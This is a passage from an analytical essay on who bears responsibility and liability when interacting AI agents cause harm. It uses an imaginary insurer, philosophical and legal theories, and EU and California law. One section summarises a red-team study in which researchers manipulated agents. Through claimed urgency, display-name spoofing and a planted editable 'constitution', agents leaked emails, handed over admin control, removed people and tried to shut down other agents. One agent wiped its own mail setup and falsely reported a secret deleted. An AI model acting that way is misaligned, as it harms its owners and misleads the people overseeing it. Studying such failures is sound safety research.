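The five degrees of one third can add up to 5/3 because each measures how close an office came to deciding the outcome, rather than its share of a total. Splitting a fixed total, such as a £5,000 repair bill, requires a different calculation. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory. To calculate it, participants are added one at a time, in every possible order, and the amount by which each one's arrival raises the probability of the outcome is averaged over all the orders. In the office case, the harm becomes certain when the third office joins. Each office comes third in a fifth of the orders, so its share is one fifth, or £1,000.

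Neither number measures blame. If 100 offices had lowered their limits, each one's degree of responsibility would be 1/98. That makes sense as a measure of causal influence, but it seems odd that a person who knowingly joined in a wrong would deserve less blame because many others joined too. Chockler and Halpern state that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) observe that people do not automatically turn a judgement about causes into one about blame.

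The numbers also depend on how the analyst models the events. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw is not a cause, although it would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst allows for Billy throwing and missing, but 1/2 if the analyst rules that out because his aim is perfect. Like Billy, two of the offices would not have caused the loss if the other three had lowered their limits in January and the rule had closed the family's claim before those two followed.

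Still, the main result does not depend on the exact figure. A contributor can be a cause without being necessary, and the argument that no one is responsible requires that no one was a cause. Besides the five offices, the decision to write the insurer's 30-day rule was a cause even by the ordinary test, because without the rule the family would have waited longer and then been paid.

### What people should have known and could have changed

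Chockler and Halpern account for foresight with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the average of a person's possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely each one seemed to that person before acting. Suppose office A's manager thought it equally likely that all four other offices would lower their limits too or that none would. If all five acted, A's degree of responsibility would be 1/3. If A acted alone, its 20 extra claims would do no harm and its degree of responsibility would be 0. A's degree of blame is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0, or 1/6.

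A manager who felt sure that nobody else would act has a degree of blame of zero. But Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be calculated from what a person should have known, rather than what they believed. Their example is a doctor who gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills the patient. The doctor had not heard of the danger, but it was well documented, and a simple test would have revealed the patient's condition. Similarly, if head office had sent every manager a timetable of all five changes, a manager who never opened it would have a degree of blame of one third by this standard.

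A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care against a kind of harm, even if they did not expect the particular event. The insurer's claims manager could easily have foreseen that a full queue combined with automatic closing would cost some customers money they were owed, even though nobody there could have predicted that this family's claim would close on a certain Tuesday. The argument for a responsibility gap is most convincing when "the harm" means the exact sequence of events, and much less so when it means the kind of harm that reasonable people guard against.

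No single office could have prevented the harm once the other four had acted, but each could have asked the others what they were planning. The claims manager alone could have prevented the loss by adding a warning before any claim closed. People also exercise control before the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have left the car at home, and people blame him for driving. Similarly, a company that cannot predict what its AI agent will do usually knows that it can't, and it still chooses whether to deploy the agent, which accounts the agent can pay from, and who watches it.

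In several of the disasters described earlier, someone had this kind of knowledge and control. Managers at the Zurich control centre had known for years that one controller worked alone at night. OpenAI restarted the tests in July 2026 after it had seen its agents use message boards. These facts make it hard to claim that nobody could have known or acted, though they do not settle how much blame anyone deserves.

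The argument is stronger when the components belong to independent parties. The two booksellers had no common manager, neither could see the other's program, and each had the right to change only its own half of the loop. Either could still have capped its price, and Amazon could have flagged a textbook listed at more than a million dollars. But when separate firms are involved, people can reasonably disagree about whose job it is to monitor how their systems interact, and perhaps nobody has been given that job.

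Some harms would still occur even if everyone took all reasonable care. Suppose the insurer had simulated changes to its limits, added a warning for old claims and tested it. Suppose customers' agents then began to withdraw and refile claims in a way that restarted the 30-day count, which nobody had seen before or had reason to expect. A valid claim could still go unpaid, and it would be unfair to blame anyone. Emergent harm can therefore occur without anyone being at fault, but the argument doesn't show that all, or even most, emergent harms are like this, and nobody has counted how many are.

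### When a void can arise

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who work with game theory, examined this possibility in papers from 2011 onwards. They call it a responsibility void when a group causes a bad outcome but no member is individually responsible for it. On their account, a member is responsible if she acted as an agent, her action was a cause on the NESS test, and she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. Because they use NESS, members can be responsible even if none was indispensable, so a void arises only if every member fails one of the other conditions.

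Several people can contribute to a harm without any of them being responsible for it. For example, two drivers might meet on a narrow road with no rule about which side to use and no time to brake. Each can swerve left or right. They pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they collide. Neither can tell what the other will do, so each option carries the same 50 per cent chance of a crash. If they crash, both drivers' choices helped cause it, but neither driver had a safer option.

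However, the void exists only among the drivers, because whoever was in charge of the road could have set a rule. The same applies to the experiment in which two language models had learned opposite rules for making way for an ambulance. Neither model had a better option by its own rule, but the person who put both on one road could have checked whether their rules conflicted. Whether a void exists can thus depend on who counts as part of the group. An analyst who includes only the agents and their immediate users will find more voids than one who also includes designers and managers.

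### Whether a gap would be a loss

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that includes demanding answers and correcting behaviour as well as blaming. People can extend some of these practices to machines, for example by correcting an AI agent that has made a mistake. Peter Königs, more cautious, asked in 2022 that those who worry about responsibility gaps say exactly when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. He argued that common fears about the consequences of such gaps do not show that they are a serious problem.

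Tigard's reply succeeds partly by using "responsibility" in a broader sense. Telling a family that the supplier has retrained the agent doesn't answer whether anyone wronged them. Königs's challenge is harder to meet. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give three reasons to worry about gaps in culpability: people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people who have been wronged have no proper target for their anger. Only the third depends on blame itself. A regulator can encourage care by fining a company for poor testing before anyone is hurt, and an insurer can owe compensation without being at fault.

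Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite a warning by the philosopher John Danaher that the wish to punish someone can also produce a scapegoat. An operator who becomes a moral crumple zone is one example. If no one did wrong, it is better to blame no one than to blame an innocent person. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023), by contrast, defends an "objective attitude" to AI systems and concludes that these systems do not undermine the ways people hold one another responsible.

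Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist and compare them with bridge collapses. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and most people can accept that nobody is culpable. They think society may accept the same for AI if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible, and does so fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, whereas people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. The objection is fair, but it makes the gap a problem of missing standards, and people can write standards that leave anyone who ignores them without an excuse.

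### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved what the philosophers only argued. Their theorem applies to systems with a mixed cycle, a loop of influence that includes at least one person and at least one AI agent. The insurer's system has such a cycle because, when the reviewer refuses a claim, the customer's agent can file it again, and the intake and assessment agents then pass it back to the reviewer.

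Tibebu and Shemtaga set four requirements, which they call axioms, for dividing responsibility for an outcome into shares among the people and AI agents in a system.

| Axiom | What it requires | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | A share goes only to someone or something whose action affected the outcome | Anyone who holds employers answerable for their staff whatever the employers did |
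| Foreseeability Bound | No share exceeds the probability with which its bearer could foresee the outcome | Defenders of strict liability, which is a duty to pay without fault |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one share reaches a set minimum | Hardly anyone |
| Completeness | The shares add up to exactly 1 | Defenders of joint liability, under which each party may owe the whole |

In the theorem, an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of the agent's beliefs the supervisor cannot infer from her own. Let a be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in such loops, and let c be the number of participants in the smallest loop. The theorem is that no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms if a is greater than 1 − 1/c.

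Given its assumptions, the proof is short. It starts with an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so under Attributability, everyone else has a share of zero. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because each would have to predict an agent that is partly unpredictable. The Foreseeability Bound then limits each member's share to 1 − a, so the shares add up to at most c × (1 − a). If this maximum is less than 1, Completeness fails.

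In the insurer's loop, c is 4. If a is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, each share can be at most 0.2. The four shares then add up to at most 0.8, leaving at least 0.2 unassigned. The result shows only that capped shares cannot add up to one if the caps are too low. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

The threshold depends on how many people and AI agents are in the smallest mixed cycle, not on how many are in the whole system. The paper's n counts only the people in the system and does not enter the threshold. In one example, a hospital has five physicians and three AI agents. Its smallest mixed cycle contains one physician and two agents, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The hospital's value of a is 0.175, far below the threshold.

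The threshold also rises as the loop gets longer, from 0.5 for two participants to 0.9 for ten. If every share is capped at 0.2, adding a fifth participant to the loop removes the shortfall. By this measure, more contributors make it easier to hold someone responsible, contrary to the usual worry about many hands.

### What the proof takes for granted

The argument depends mostly on the Foreseeability Bound, which is much stronger than the ordinary idea of foresight. If a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does, the bound would limit his share of responsibility to 0.0001. Completeness would then fail for a single person, without any AI or any loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound by citing proposals to make liability proportional to the probability that a defendant caused a harm, but that probability is assessed after the harm has happened.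 For the driver it is 1, however unlikely the death was when he set off.

The claim that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − a is also doubtful. It assumes that someone with little information about an agent cannot foresee what happens. If a loop leads to delays on nine days out of ten, the reviewer can predict a delay with 90 per cent confidence while knowing nothing about the agent's reasoning. An intermediate step in the paper's appendix adds the outcome's ordinary frequency to the limit on foresight, but the final limit leaves it out. The limit therefore fails for common harms, which are the ones a careful company should have noticed.

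Another difficulty is that people outside the loop can affect the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, because an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the members respond. But it can change what they respond to. The claims manager is outside the insurer's loop, yet her quota determines how long the reviewer spends on each claim. The supplier that trained the assessment agent and the executive who bought it also affected the outcome. Assigning all of them zero responsibility leaves out most of the people one would ordinarily think of blaming.

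However, the axioms allow AI agents to bear shares of responsibility. Three of the four participants in the insurer's loop are software. If only people can be responsible, the reviewer is the only participant who can bear a share, and the missing share is 0.8 rather than 0.2. Even when the shares add up to 1, a large part of the total may belong to programs that cannot apologise, pay or be ashamed.

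Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. Their proof sets a maximum for each member's foresight but no minimum. Four members with a cap of 0.5 could each have actual foresight of 0.1, and their shares would then total at most 0.4. To rule this out, they appeal to the NESS test and assume that the foresight of all the causes adds up to at least 1. The NESS test only identifies causes, so it doesn't imply this. They therefore haven't proved that there is a "sharp phase transition" between systems that people can and cannot govern.

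Completeness is also open to question. In an example by Mu and Najib, two automated cars approach an icy junction, and neither brakes. If both had braked, there would still have been a 12 per cent chance of a crash, because one car fails to stop 20 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Their method gives the cars shares of responsibility of 0.64 and 0.24, which add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that nobody could have removed. Tibebu and Shemtaga would regard such a remainder as a failure of governance, but here it is due to the ice.

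A defender of joint liability would object to Completeness for a different reason. If four parties each owe the victim the full sum, their duties add up to four times the loss, although the victim collects only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise joint liability as a precedent for arrangements that could work above their threshold. A defender of strict liability would drop the Foreseeability Bound, at least for the duty to pay. Neither defender has to refute the theorem, because it applies only to people who accept all the axioms.

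The paper reports that simulations of 3,000 synthetic systems confirmed every prediction. The program drew autonomy scores and networks at random and calculated the shortfall with the formula from the proof. That formula gives a positive number exactly when *a* exceeds the threshold, so any other result would have meant a programming error. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the simulations test only the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

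Real systems may also be far from the threshold. For *a* to exceed 0.75, every AI agent in the loop would have to act outside what its supervisor would approve more than three-quarters of the time, and an insurer would probably stop using such an agent within a day. The theorem does not prove that nobody is responsible, but it is still of some use as a warning. A company that promises to divide responsibility strictly by foresight will sometimes leave part of it unassigned, and loops between people and agents are a sensible place to look for that part.

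### Duties that do not depend on blame

The family with the damaged roof needs the money it is owed and would probably also like to know what happened. Other customers need the insurer to change the process. Somebody has a duty to meet each of these needs, whether or not a culprit is found.

The duty to repair falls most naturally on the insurer, because it sold the policy and can afford to pay. The duty to explain belongs to whoever can bring the records together. The office managers and the two suppliers cannot do this, but the claims manager could if her contracts gave her access to the suppliers' logs. The duty to prevent a repetition falls on people who can change how the components connect. In this case, they might add a warning before a claim closes, or require offices to tell one another before changing their limits. A person can have this duty just because she now knows about the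 problem, even if she did nothing wrong.

*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) goes further and argues that the word "responsibility" hides such differences, so that a more varied moral vocabulary would serve better. This may be right for philosophical analysis, but people in an organisation need to hear that something is their responsibility, or each will assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

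People can also take on a duty that nobody could have forced on them. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he didn't. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose "shared responsibilization" for responsibility gaps in medicine, in which those involved together take responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. But this relies on goodwill, which may be scarce when compensating for the harm is expensive.

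A community can also separate duties from sanctions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to pay for harm if it cannot reach the owner, even though nobody thinks the ship is guilty. They suggest treating some AI agents similarly, particularly those that keep running after their owner dies or disappears. This would help a victim only if the agent had money or something else worth seizing. The insurer's agents have a known owner, so there is little reason to sanction them instead of the company.

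The insurer can assign these duties before it connects any agents, by deciding who will pay, who will collect the records and who may stop the process. It cannot decide in advance who will deserve blame, because that depends on what each person later learns and does.

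## Tracing a harm and assigning liability for it

Someone may have to pay for a harm whether or not they were at fault, but companies and courts usually want to know what happened before deciding who bears the final cost. When several AI agents are involved, finding out what happened can be hard even if everyone cooperates.

Suppose a customer of the imaginary insurer has already paid her plumber £900 and claims the money back. Her AI agent attaches the plumber's invoice, which shows the plumber's bank account. The insurer has recently added a field to the claim record for the account to pay, and the intake agent fills it with the account number on the newest document, as its specification requires. The assessment agent checks the sum and the policy wording, but nobody has asked it to check accounts. The payment agent sends the £900 to the account in the record. Because the sum is below £1,000,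 no person looks at the claim. The plumber has now received £1,800 and goes bankrupt before anyone notices the mistake.

### Cause and authority

Causal attribution means finding the steps that caused a harm. Principal attribution means finding out which person or organisation (the principal) an agent acted for, and whether that principal had authorised the step.

The £900 would have reached the customer if the intake agent had left the field empty, or if either later agent had compared the account with the customer's own. Nobody authorised a payment to the plumber. The customer authorised her agent to file a claim, not to redirect the money. The claims manager authorised automatic payments below £1,000, but she never decided that an invoice was a reliable source for the customer's account number.

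A small change in the facts can alter who is liable for a harm while barely changing how it happened. If the customer's agent had typed the plumber's account number into the insurer's form, the money would have taken the same route. But the insurer could then say that it had followed the customer's instruction, and she might have to bear the £900 loss.

### Three ways tracing can fail

The records needed to trace a harm may be missing. At the insurer, each supplier logs only its own agent, and nobody logs the hand-offs. Anita Srinivasan, then a law student, argues in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and difficult to reconstruct.

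Complete records may still be hard to read. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators needed AI agents to get through the transcripts. Records can also contain every event but lack the reasons for decisions. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a bank transaction with a risk score of 0.72 that passes because only scores of 0.75 or more go to a reviewer. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs to know both the score and why someone chose 0.75 as the threshold. Many logs would let an engineer repeat the decision but wouldn't let anyone judge whether it was sensible.

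Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence that a good record contains. He judges that a system of fixed rules supplies five of them automatically, while a system of AI agents supplies none in full. He based this judgment on his own framework and has not measured what working systems supply.

The third difficulty is diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions together cause a harm and no single one is decisive. When the insurer's five offices together overloaded the reviewers, no single decision caused the overload, so even a perfect log could not have identified one. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) mentions German petrol stations, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. Even with a record of every price change, someone would still have to decide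 how to divide the blame.

### Software that looks for the culprit

Because logs are long, researchers have tried to automate causal attribution. The best-known test, Who&When, contains 184 logs of tasks that teams of language-model agents failed. Each log is labelled with the agent responsible and the step of its decisive mistake. When the test appeared in 2025, the best published method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

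Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, repeated the test with a single language model, Qwen2.5-72B, and added a method of their own.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Model judges one step at a time | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Model repeatedly halves the log to narrow down the error | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Du and Chen's method, limited to reading the log | 40.8% | 32.1% |

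Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the best current models may do better. Specialised training may also help, as a 2025 project, AgenTracer, reported that a small model trained to find such errors outperformed much larger general ones. But at the accuracy shown in the table, a company that used these methods to decide which supplier to discipline would accuse the wrong one about half the time. Civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, and a method that finds the right step in a third of cases wouldn't meet that standard without other evidence.

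The labels also have a weakness, since only one agent is marked as responsible in each log. In 58.7 per cent of the logs, Du and Chen found another agent that was supposed to check or direct the work but stayed silent throughout the decisive error. A method that attributed the failure to both agents might explain it better but get a lower score.

### A record that rival companies can check

Du and Chen designed Audita for groups of robots and AI agents from several companies, each with a reason to blame the others. It works in five steps:

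1. Each participant signs its messages with a cryptographic key. It also lists the earlier messages it acted on and states what effect its command should have.
2. A recorder seals the messages into a log that all the companies can check and none can alter unnoticed.
3. After a harm, the program discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
4. It runs the events again with a remaining command removed, to see whether the harm still happens. From this it calculates a degree of responsibility for each participant, with the same 1/(k + 1) measure as Chockler and Halpern.
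5. It compares each participant's conduct with duties that the companies registered beforehand.

Audita finds a participant culpable only if it contributed to the harm and breached one of its own duties. In the £900 case, the intake agent and the payment agent both contributed, but both did what their specifications required. Audita would report that both were involved but neither was culpable. That verdict would be useful because it would show that nobody had a duty to confirm the account, but it would not identify who should have created that duty.

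Findings of culpability therefore depend heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8 per cent of incidents. The companies largely determine the finding when they write the list, and the one with the most bargaining power may write it in its own favour.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with some planted faults. They measured how far each method's responsibility scores were from the correct ones, so an error of 0 is perfect. The error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for dividing responsibility with the Shapley value, and 0.159 for Audita. On a weaker model, though, the Shapley value did better than Audita.

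In a second test, on simulated robot accidents, Audita made no errors. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the result shows only that the program applies the definition correctly, and courts may not accept that definition.

In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita identified no culprit, but the language-model judges named one every time, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer. A manager who gives a log to a chatbot and asks who was at fault will probably get a name even if nobody was, and the person named could easily be the reviewer.

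Audita has considerable limits outside the laboratory. An exact re-run requires fixed versions of every model, and the insurer can't re-run its reviewer or its claims manager at all. The log also omits anything the participants arrange elsewhere. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the recorded channel, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. Audita also can't handle harm that builds up gradually with no identifiable moment of occurrence, which excludes many cases of diffuse causation. In the Who&When test, where it could only read a finished log, it did no better than the language models.

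### Whose instruction the agent followed

A signature shows which account sent an order, but not whether the sender was entitled to give it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show how hard it can be to determine whether a sender has that authority. They ran six agents for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to a chat server and few restrictions on what it could do to its own computer. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

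The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One researcher told an agent he was in a hurry, and received a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

Another researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel they had been using, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the agent had no access to the earlier conversation, so it accepted the display name as proof of identity, deleted its memory files and handed over administrative control. An investigator who checked only the display name, and not the account ID, would wrongly conclude that the owner had ordered this.

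A third case is harder to trace. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and shared the link with other agents, explaining what the document was for. Ash's records would show it following rules it had helped to write. An investigator would need the editing history of the document, which was stored elsewhere, to find out who had given the orders.

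The dispute over fault is clearest in a case where someone other than Ash's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after asking her to confirm, it wiped its own email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The paper is inconsistent about the damage, since its discussion says Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server".

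Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent such wide powers, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open. The law might not have to pick just one, because the people and companies involved controlled different things and several could be at fault at once.

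The study shows that such failures can happen but does not measure how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause them, and the agents resisted some attempts. The paper explains that a language model receives instructions and documents as the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell an order from something it is only supposed to read. This problem extends well beyond the six agents in the study. Software outside the model therefore has to establish who is giving the orders, for example by checking account IDs and permissions before a payment.

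### The £900 in court

The customer can claim her £900 without tracing anything, because the insurer owes it to her under the policy and can't clear that debt by paying somebody else. She can sue for breach of contract, and the insurer has to pay her regardless of what its agents did. The insurer can ask the plumber to return the money, since he had no right to it, but he is bankrupt. The rest of the dispute is about whether the insurer can pass on its loss.

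To win a negligence claim against the first supplier, the insurer would have to show that the supplier owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. The supplier would reply that its agent met the specification and that the insurer had added the new field. English and American courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, unless the defendant had taken on responsibility for preventing them. The contract between the two companies will probably matter more, and suppliers often use such contracts to limit their liability.

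**Agency law.** A principal is bound by what an agent does with its authority, and an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In law, however, only a person or a company can be an agent, so courts tend to treat software's output as the act of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded a passenger about C$650 in damages because a chatbot on Air Canada's website had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to the insurer's payment agent.

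Under **product liability** law, the maker of a defective product is liable for injuries and property damage it causes, generally without proof that the maker was careless. This does little for the insurer, which has lost only money, though it would matter greatly if a robot had injured someone.

**Joint and several liability.** Each liable party may owe the victim the whole loss, and the one that pays can claim contributions from the others. Suppose three companies caused a £10,000 loss, a court put their shares of the fault at 40, 40 and 20 per cent, and the first company is bankrupt. The victim could then claim the full £10,000 from either of the other two, including the one with a 20 per cent share.

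| | Each owes only its share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer (40%) | £4,000 | £6,667 |
| First supplier (40%) | Nothing, as it is bankrupt | Nothing, as it is bankrupt |
| Second supplier (20%) | £2,000 | £3,333 |
| Victim receives | £6,000 | £10,000 |

The second column assumes that the two solvent companies split the missing £4,000 in proportion to their own shares. Joint liability protects the victim at the expense of whichever companies still have money. Many places use a mixture. In California, for example, defendants are jointly liable for a victim's economic losses, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

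### Agents chosen while the work is under way

Srinivasan argues that these doctrines assume somebody chose the parts of the system in advance. In newer systems, a coordinating agent may pick specialist agents from other companies while it works, without a person approving the combination. Suppose the insurer's payment agent now selects an outside agent to verify the account for each payment. Srinivasan argues that this creates three problems.

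A manufacturer who assembles a product can be liable for its parts, but it is unclear whether the developer of the payment agent "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified. The chain of authority is also broken, because the insurer never authorised this particular verification agent and may not know that it exists. Finally, a court can divide fault among the companies only if it knows what passed between their agents, and often nobody has kept that information.

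Existing law offers a good answer to many of these difficulties, since courts have long dealt with multiple causes and uncertain evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The injured man couldn't prove which, so the California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could show that he had not fired the shot. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the same court allowed a patient who woke from surgery with an injured shoulder to sue the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, although he could not say who had hurt him. Courts are also familiar with delegation. A building firm that lets its foreman choose subcontractors usually cannot escape its promise to a customer by saying that it never approved the electrician.

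The reply is strongest when the victim dealt with a known company, as the insurer's customer did, and weaker when the victim is a stranger. A bystander can't sue a company whose agent she has never heard of. Shifting the burden of proof won't help her either if all the agents and their owners met a reasonable standard, because both hunters in *Summers* had been careless. Srinivasan's point about evidence is therefore stronger than her point about doctrine, and it mainly affects how companies divide a loss among themselves.

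### Rules in California and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. When the systems of three companies interact, the law's wording denies all three this defence, since each developed or used AI, although Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses it. The gap in the law is that it removes one defence without creating any new liability. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of others.

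The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and several of its rules suit systems with many parts:

- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it, and of the product's ability to keep learning.
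- If a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it. The defendant can try to prove otherwise.
- If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

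A manufacturer is also liable for a faulty component that another company connects to its product, if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. According to the directive's preamble, merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent. Courts will have to decide how this applies to a developer whose agent chooses its own partners.

The directive would not help with the £900, because it covers death, injury, property damage and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim under it. The European Commission had also proposed a directive that would have made claims about negligent use of AI easier to prove. That might have been more useful to someone with a financial loss, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

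The EU AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce. It does not itself compensate victims, though a breach can help prove a claim under other laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no legal category for agents. When an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, up to three parties have duties: the provider of the model, the provider of the finished system, and the deployer that uses it.

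For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must assess risks, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must also agree in writing with most of its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. This last duty comes close to requiring the shared records that the insurer lacks.

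But the insurer's claims process probably isn't high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The list doesn't mention claims on home insurance. These duties also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

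### Whether companies must report incidents yet

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Omnibus postponed it. According to Legal 500, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, Article 73 already applies. But Section 1 contains the rules that define a high-risk system, and until those rules apply, Article 73 arguably has no systems to cover. In practice, the duty therefore probably starts on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

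The EU did not postpone the rules for providers of general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate article. Companies may also report when they are unsure whether they have to, as in the case Hennis (2026) describes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

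The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and took comments until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the draft for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by one system. They want it to cover harm from interactions between systems, harm that accumulates over many events, and reports from outsiders such as researchers and whistleblowers.

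Their criticism of the draft is reasonable, although the Act already defines a serious incident as one that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly". Rewriting the guidance would not be enough for two of their own examples, the German petrol prices and the Flash Crash, because the Act's high-risk list includes neither fuel pricing nor share trading. Guidance cannot add to that list, so the law would have to change.

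### Five proposals for change

Reformers have proposed making someone pay for a harm even if they were not at fault, spreading the cost through insurance or a fund, requiring better records, and appointing independent investigators. These proposals solve different parts of the problem, and a country could adopt all of them.

| Proposal | Who pays | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
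| Strict liability | The company that the law names, often through its prices | Care, and less use of risky systems | The law may name a company that cannot prevent the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Companies, through premiums | Care, if premiums reflect each company's risk | Insurers may not be able to estimate the risk |
| Compensation fund | An industry, through a levy | Little care, if everyone pays the same rate | Careful companies subsidise careless ones |
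| Mandatory traceability | Companies that build and run agents | Keeping evidence and choosing identifiable partners | It pays no victim by itself |
| Independent investigation | Usually taxpayers | Openness about mistakes | It works only if companies act on the findings |

Making one company strictly liable can give it a reason to take precautions that it would not take if liability were shared. Suppose checking bank accounts would cost £30,000 a year and prevent 50 losses of £900, or £45,000 in total. If the insurer bears all the losses, it gains £15,000 by adding the check. If the law splits every loss equally among the insurer and its two suppliers, a company that adds the check alone spends £30,000 to save itself £15,000, so none of them will do so. They could agree to share the cost, but such an agreement is harder to reach when there are many companies or when they have never dealt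 with each other.

It is difficult to decide which company should be liable. Srinivasan suggests, as one option, presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That developer can limit which partners its agent chooses, but it may know nothing about home insurance. The insurer that set the £1,000 limit is better able to prevent a wrong payment. A customer would find it easier to use a rule that the company she dealt with must pay first. A 2018 British law sets a similar rule for self-driving cars, under which the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

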